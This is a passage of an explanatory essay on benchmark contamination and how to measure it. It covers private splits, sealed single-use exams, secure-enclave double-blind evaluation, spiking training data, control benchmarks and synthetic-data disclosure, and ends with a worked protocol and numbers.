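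Developers sometimes draw conclusions from much smaller samples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle solver that scored 76.1% on the public tasks used to tune it and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. It takes the 3-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting. But each set has only 120 tasks, so the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and the true difference could be anywhere from a 14-point drop on the semi-private tasks to an 8-point gain. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) gives better evidence that the two sets are alike, since different approaches score about the same on both, but it also warns that 120 tasks give little statistical power.

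Miller's own example needs only 969 items to detect a 3-point difference because it compares two models on the same questions. Different public and private questions can't be paired this way, but each reworded item can be paired with its original. If rewording changes the result on 10% of items, about 870 pairs are enough to detect a 3-point drop.

Asking each question several times also helps when a model's answers vary. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowered the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The evaluator has to average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. According to *evalci*, treating them as separate questions can make the standard error look less than a third of its true size.

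### Keeping the items independent of the model

Public benchmark items seldom stay out of training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recovered 9.1% of HumanEval from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% from Hy3-preview-Base, two models that leaked far less of it than ERNIE did.

A private split is the simplest protection, provided that nobody leaks it. The main drawback is the work of writing the problems. Only 57% of the problems written for GSM1k were kept, and at that rate a private split of 3,660 problems would require writing about 6,400.

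Every score a developer receives on the private split reveals a little about that split. Organisers can limit this with the Ladder or Thresholdout, but if the split has only a few thousand items, it is safer to score each model once, at its release. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate graphical interfaces, returns only overall figures from its private set. Items can also leak through a language model that marks the answers, so *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, requires users to run the marking model themselves or use a service that guarantees not to train on what it receives.

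Keeping test items secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on train-test overlap that unless a trustworthy third party can see the hidden items, everyone has to rely on one organisation's judgement that the items are valid.

A single-use exam avoids this by publishing the items afterwards. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes one modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

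1. The organisers publish the rules, such as answer formats and time limits, but keep the problems secret, and even the types of task.
2. They collect problems from outside contributors, who normally may not enter models. They then publish a *hash* of the encrypted exam, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. Developers hand over a finished model, or commit to one version of a model that runs on their own servers.
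4. The organisers test every model with the same software.
5. They publish the problems, the marking code and the results.

Checking benchmarks for faulty problems matters because such problems can hide real differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two had made the same number on the original.

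The exam needs new problems every time and organisers whom everyone trusts. Developers can still train many versions and enter the one that does best on their own tests, though they can't choose by the exam score. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the organisers can't see whether some other system helps with the answers. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to detect changes during the exam, but acknowledge that this is not a guarantee. They would report models that run on developers' servers separately. When they wrote their proposal, they had not yet run a pilot.

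Sealed problems may also resemble older material on the web, but writing them after the developer has frozen the model at least rules out leakage of the problems themselves. Zhang and colleagues recall that when outsiders tested GPT-4 on programming problems from Codeforces, it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. That gap is far too large to be luck, although the newer problems may also have been harder.

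A program can make new items cheaply from recent documents, as *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* does with each half-year's research papers in eight fields. But the items stay new only until developers train the next models, and scores from different years are hard to compare because each batch may differ in difficulty. Running a few old, frozen models on every batch would show how much the difficulty had changed.

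### Testing a closed model without showing its owner the questions

When an evaluator tests a closed model in the usual way, every question goes to the developer's servers. The evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, and *GUIGuard-Bench* runs its private set only with such a promise. But a promise doesn't rule out accidents. *TRUCE* (2024) described two alternatives: a third party trusted with both the model and the questions, or a computer that keeps each side's material hidden from the other. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) carried out the second with a commercial model.

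Their method uses a *secure enclave*, a processor that encrypts its working memory so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The processor also holds a secret key, installed at the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it is running.

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it with software that both sides have agreed on.
2. Each side checks the signed hash to confirm that the enclave is running that software.
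3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The evaluator has to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company will not work together to break the protection. The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had ever processed, drawn from a reserve of the safety benchmark AILuminate. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, held the questions and marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%, and found that the main burden was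 legal agreements and code review.

The pilot gave weaker protection than the full design. Rewriting the model to use only open software would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computer, ran the service that verified the enclave's signature, and employed half of the researchers. An evaluator who distrusted Google would want someone else in at least one of those roles. Larger models will need many linked processors, which the researchers have not yet tried.

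An enclave does not show that the developer submitted the same model that customers use. The evaluator could check this roughly by asking both models some public questions. An enclave also does not limit distribution targeting, which requires no access to the questions.

### Spiking the training data

Another approach is to assume that some contamination will happen and try to subtract its effect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers insert some randomly chosen test items into the training data, each repeated a known number of times. As in a drug trial, random selection means that the inserted and withheld items differ only by chance, so any systematic difference in how the model handles them comes from the insertion.

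After training, the developer calculates a memorisation signal for each of these items, for example the average probability the model assigns to its words. A simple curve with two parameters converts the signal into the probability that an item was in the training data. The developer applies this curve to the rest of the benchmark and corrects the score:

corrected score = average over items of [ *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *y* ]

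Here *c* is the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. The researchers estimate *q*, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen the item, from another language model's confidence in the right answer. If the model gets an item right, but *c* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.4, the item counts as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 of a correct answer.

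Wei and colleagues tested the correction on Hubble, a set of language models trained in pairs. The models in each pair had the same training, except that one was also trained on test items, some repeated up to 256 times. The correction should recover the score of the clean model, trained without those items. In each simulated test, 30% of the 500 items were contaminated. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points, for the raw score, a simpler correction that gives less weight to items the model has probably memorised, and the formula above.

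| Contaminated items | Raw score | Less weight | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Seen 16 times | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Seen 64 or 256 times, hard items only | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The formula works well when contamination is heavy and random. Items seen only once are almost impossible to identify, but they also inflate the score very little. The most difficult case is when the leaked items are the hard ones. The remaining items are then too easy to represent the benchmark, and even with the formula the error is 15 points.

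Spiking required only ten inserted items to fit the memorisation curve, though predicting *q* took several hundred clean ones. A curve fitted to Wikipedia passages often worked on test items too, so developers might not need to spike every benchmark. This could fail for a model trained on thousands of imitations of a benchmark, because the model may assign a high probability to anything in the same style. A curve fitted to inserted and withheld items from the benchmark itself would account for this.

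The evidence so far comes only from simulations with exact copies, and paraphrases may leave a weaker signal. The method also relies on the developer to insert the items honestly. It deliberately does not correct for distribution targeting, because Wei and colleagues treat any benefit that spreads to items outside the training data as part of generalisation.

### Testing something wider

Measuring the transfer gap requires problems from outside the test distribution. One option is to make the private set deliberately unlike the public one, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for ARC-AGI-3. This was expensive. The Foundation set up its own game studio and had ten people try each game, and *ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of testing one leading model at tens of thousands of dollars. Using a different private set also gives up the main advantage of a matched split, since a lower private score may only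 mean that the private items are harder.

**Control benchmarks** take less work because they often exist already. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that every benchmark score be reported with a score on a control from the same field, on which the model performs well above chance. But an evaluator who chooses the control after seeing the results can pick one that supports either conclusion, and if the evaluator announces it beforehand, developers can train towards it. Publishing a hash, as in Cruz and Aji's exam, can prevent both problems. The evaluator chooses the control and publishes only the control's hash before the developer freezes the model, then reveals the control after the test so that everyone can confirm it was chosen beforehand.

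**Rewording** the items takes even less work, but it tests only whether a model can handle unfamiliar wording, and Wei and colleagues note that synthetic comparison items may differ in other ways. Rewording both the public items and the private split would make the result easier to interpret. If the score drops only on the public items, the model has probably memorised their wording. If it drops equally on both, either the model relies on the benchmark's familiar style or the rewording made the problems harder. Testing people on both versions could help distinguish these two explanations.

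The most direct method is to **declare the wider population of tasks and sample from it**. For a benchmark of programming assistants, this might mean listing 200 kinds of task that programmers do, drawing some at random and writing items for each. The number of kinds then matters as much as the number of items. If a model's accuracy varies between kinds with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test covering 10 kinds has a standard error of at least 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many items it has. With 40 kinds, the minimum falls to 2.4 points. Cruz and Aji would keep the types of task secret for a similar reason, and admit that a small exam might mostly reflect what its committee happened to include. The method fails if the list leaves out tasks that are hard to mark, such as designing a large program, because the score would then describe only the easily marked ones.

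**Equal preparation** of all the models has the best experimental support of these methods, but it requires access to their weights and measures their potential instead of their performance as released. Fine-tuning results also depend on the choice of dataset. Wang and Heckel's reinforcement learning method gave steadier results, which varied by less than 1 point with the choice of its single example question.

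### What developers could disclose, and who could check it

Developers know what they trained on and could publish it. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models in 2024 and found adequate public information on train-test overlap for nine. Four of the nine had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and figures. The researchers also tried to get developers to measure overlap with the same scripts and benchmarks. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but few others had an incentive to join.

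Disclosure has not improved much since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed train-test overlap. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the questions and the list of companies had changed.

Most overlap figures also share the weaknesses of the text matching used to calculate them. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a match in HumanEval that was only part of the usual definition of a prime number. A developer could also truthfully report no overlap after training a model on a million imitations of the benchmark. To reveal distribution targeting, developers would need to describe their synthetic data, including its purpose and its *seeds* (the example problems or documents given to the generator).

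Existing disclosure schemes cover only part of this. The Transparency Index covers the five largest sources of synthetic data and the main purpose of each. A set of 100,000 word problems at 200 tokens each comes to 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a training corpus of several trillion, so it might not be among the five. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that the summary's section on synthetic data covers whether the provider used any, of what type, and which models generated it. Those answers don't show what the provider told the models to imitate.

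A more useful statement would give, for each synthetic dataset, the generator, the seeds, the instructions, its share of training and any benchmark scores that guided its design. Anyone can check such a statement if the training data and generation records are public. For a closed model, a regulator with the power to inspect records or an independent auditor bound to secrecy would have to check it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly recommends that developers give the full details of sensitive safety tests to an independent third party.

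An auditor could read a random sample of the instructions sent to the generator and compare the seeds with published benchmarks. Instructions are better evidence than a stated purpose, because a developer can describe nearly any dataset as general practice in mathematics. Checking that the records are complete is harder. Models are trained in several stages, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that companies do not always keep good track of the data used in each. Canary strings and recitation tests can catch some false statements about overlap, but an outsider has no comparable test for an undisclosed set of imitations.

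*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that membership tests and cryptographic methods could reduce how much developers must reveal to rule out contamination. For instance, a secure enclave could in principle compare secret training data with secret test items and release only how much they overlap. Trask and colleagues' pilot tested a finished model, which is a much smaller task than searching its training data.

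### One protocol, with numbers

These pieces can be combined. Suppose an organisation wants to know how well AI models handle the arithmetic that pupils do at school.

1. It publishes a list of 200 kinds of task, such as word problems, reading a timetable and finding the mistake in someone else's working. This list defines the target tasks.
2. It writes 7,320 word problems as the main benchmark and divides them at random into equal public and private halves.
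3. It secretly draws 40 kinds of task from the list, writes 3,660 control items covering all 40, and publishes a hash of the file along with its plan for analysing the results.
4. A developer freezes a new model, provides an earlier version for comparison, and gives an auditor a statement about overlap and synthetic data.
5. The organisation runs both versions in a secure enclave and releases only the totals.
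6. It then publishes the control items and draws new ones for the next round.

Suppose the results, in percent, are as follows.

| | Public items | Private split | Control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| New version | 82 | 78 | 62 |

The developer could advertise a 12-point improvement on the public items, but the new version scores 4 points lower on the private split than on those items. The standard error is 0.9, so the true gap is probably between 2 and 6 points. Contamination or repeated tuning has inflated the public score. If the developer had spiked the training data, the corrected public score would help distinguish the two. A corrected score of about 78 would suggest contamination, while one that stayed near 82 would suggest tuning or reworded copies the correction missed.

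The other 8 points are a real improvement on word problems of this kind. The improvement on the control items is 2 points, which gives a transfer ratio of 2/8, or 0.25. If the two versions get different results on a fifth of the items, and the improvement varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 5 points, the control improvement has a standard error of about 1.1 points and the transfer ratio could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. So most of the improvement on word problems did not carry over to the control items, and a school should expect a gain of about 2 points on its pupils' work.

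With 500 items in each set, we could conclude very little from the same scores. The sampling gap could be anywhere from −1 to 9 points, and the control improvement from −2 to 6. The full version needs 10,980 items, which would require about 19,000 drafts at GSM1k's rejection rate. An organisation with a budget for only 1,000 items per set could still detect sampling gaps of about 6 points.

Some of these steps are routine, such as private splits, which Kaggle has long used and several language model benchmarks also have. Trask and colleagues have shown that the enclave works for a small commercial model. Equal preparation, which the organisation could add for models with open weights, has worked in experiments on small models. The sealed exam is still a proposal, and spiking has been tested only in simulation. Neither drawing controls at random from a published list nor auditing the seeds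 of synthetic data has had a comparable trial so far.

### How developers would adapt

A control benchmark works best the first time it is used, because once developers know about it, they can choose to train on it like any other benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses a developer who wants to raise a model's place in a ranking that combines several benchmarks, and who can choose which of them to train on and how hard. If the ranking depends only on which model does better on each benchmark, and doing better on one never lowers a model's overall place, the developer's best strategy is to gain as much as possible on every benchmark chosen.

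In the hundred-skill example, suppose the benchmark tests 10 skills and the control tests 10 others. A developer who trains on imitations of both raises accuracy on all 20 from 60% to 90%. Both scores rise by 30 points, so the transfer ratio appears to be 1. But accuracy on the target tasks rises only from 60% to 66%, so the true ratio is 0.2.

Drawing the control tasks at random from a long list makes this strategy much less rewarding. A developer who doesn't know which 40 kinds of task will come up can prepare only by improving the model on many of the 200, which is the improvement the test is meant to measure. The developer may still train on each kind separately, without making the model better at tasks outside the list. That doesn't matter to a customer whose tasks are all on the list, but the score would then not indicate how well the model does other tasks.

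Developers would also learn from each published exam. After several rounds they would have hundreds of examples of most kinds of task, and could generate imitations that matched the writers' usual wording and difficulty. The organisers could respond by changing the writers and adding new kinds of task to the list. They could also give the new items to older models to check whether the items had become harder. The organisers would have to keep paying for this work as long as people relied on the scores.
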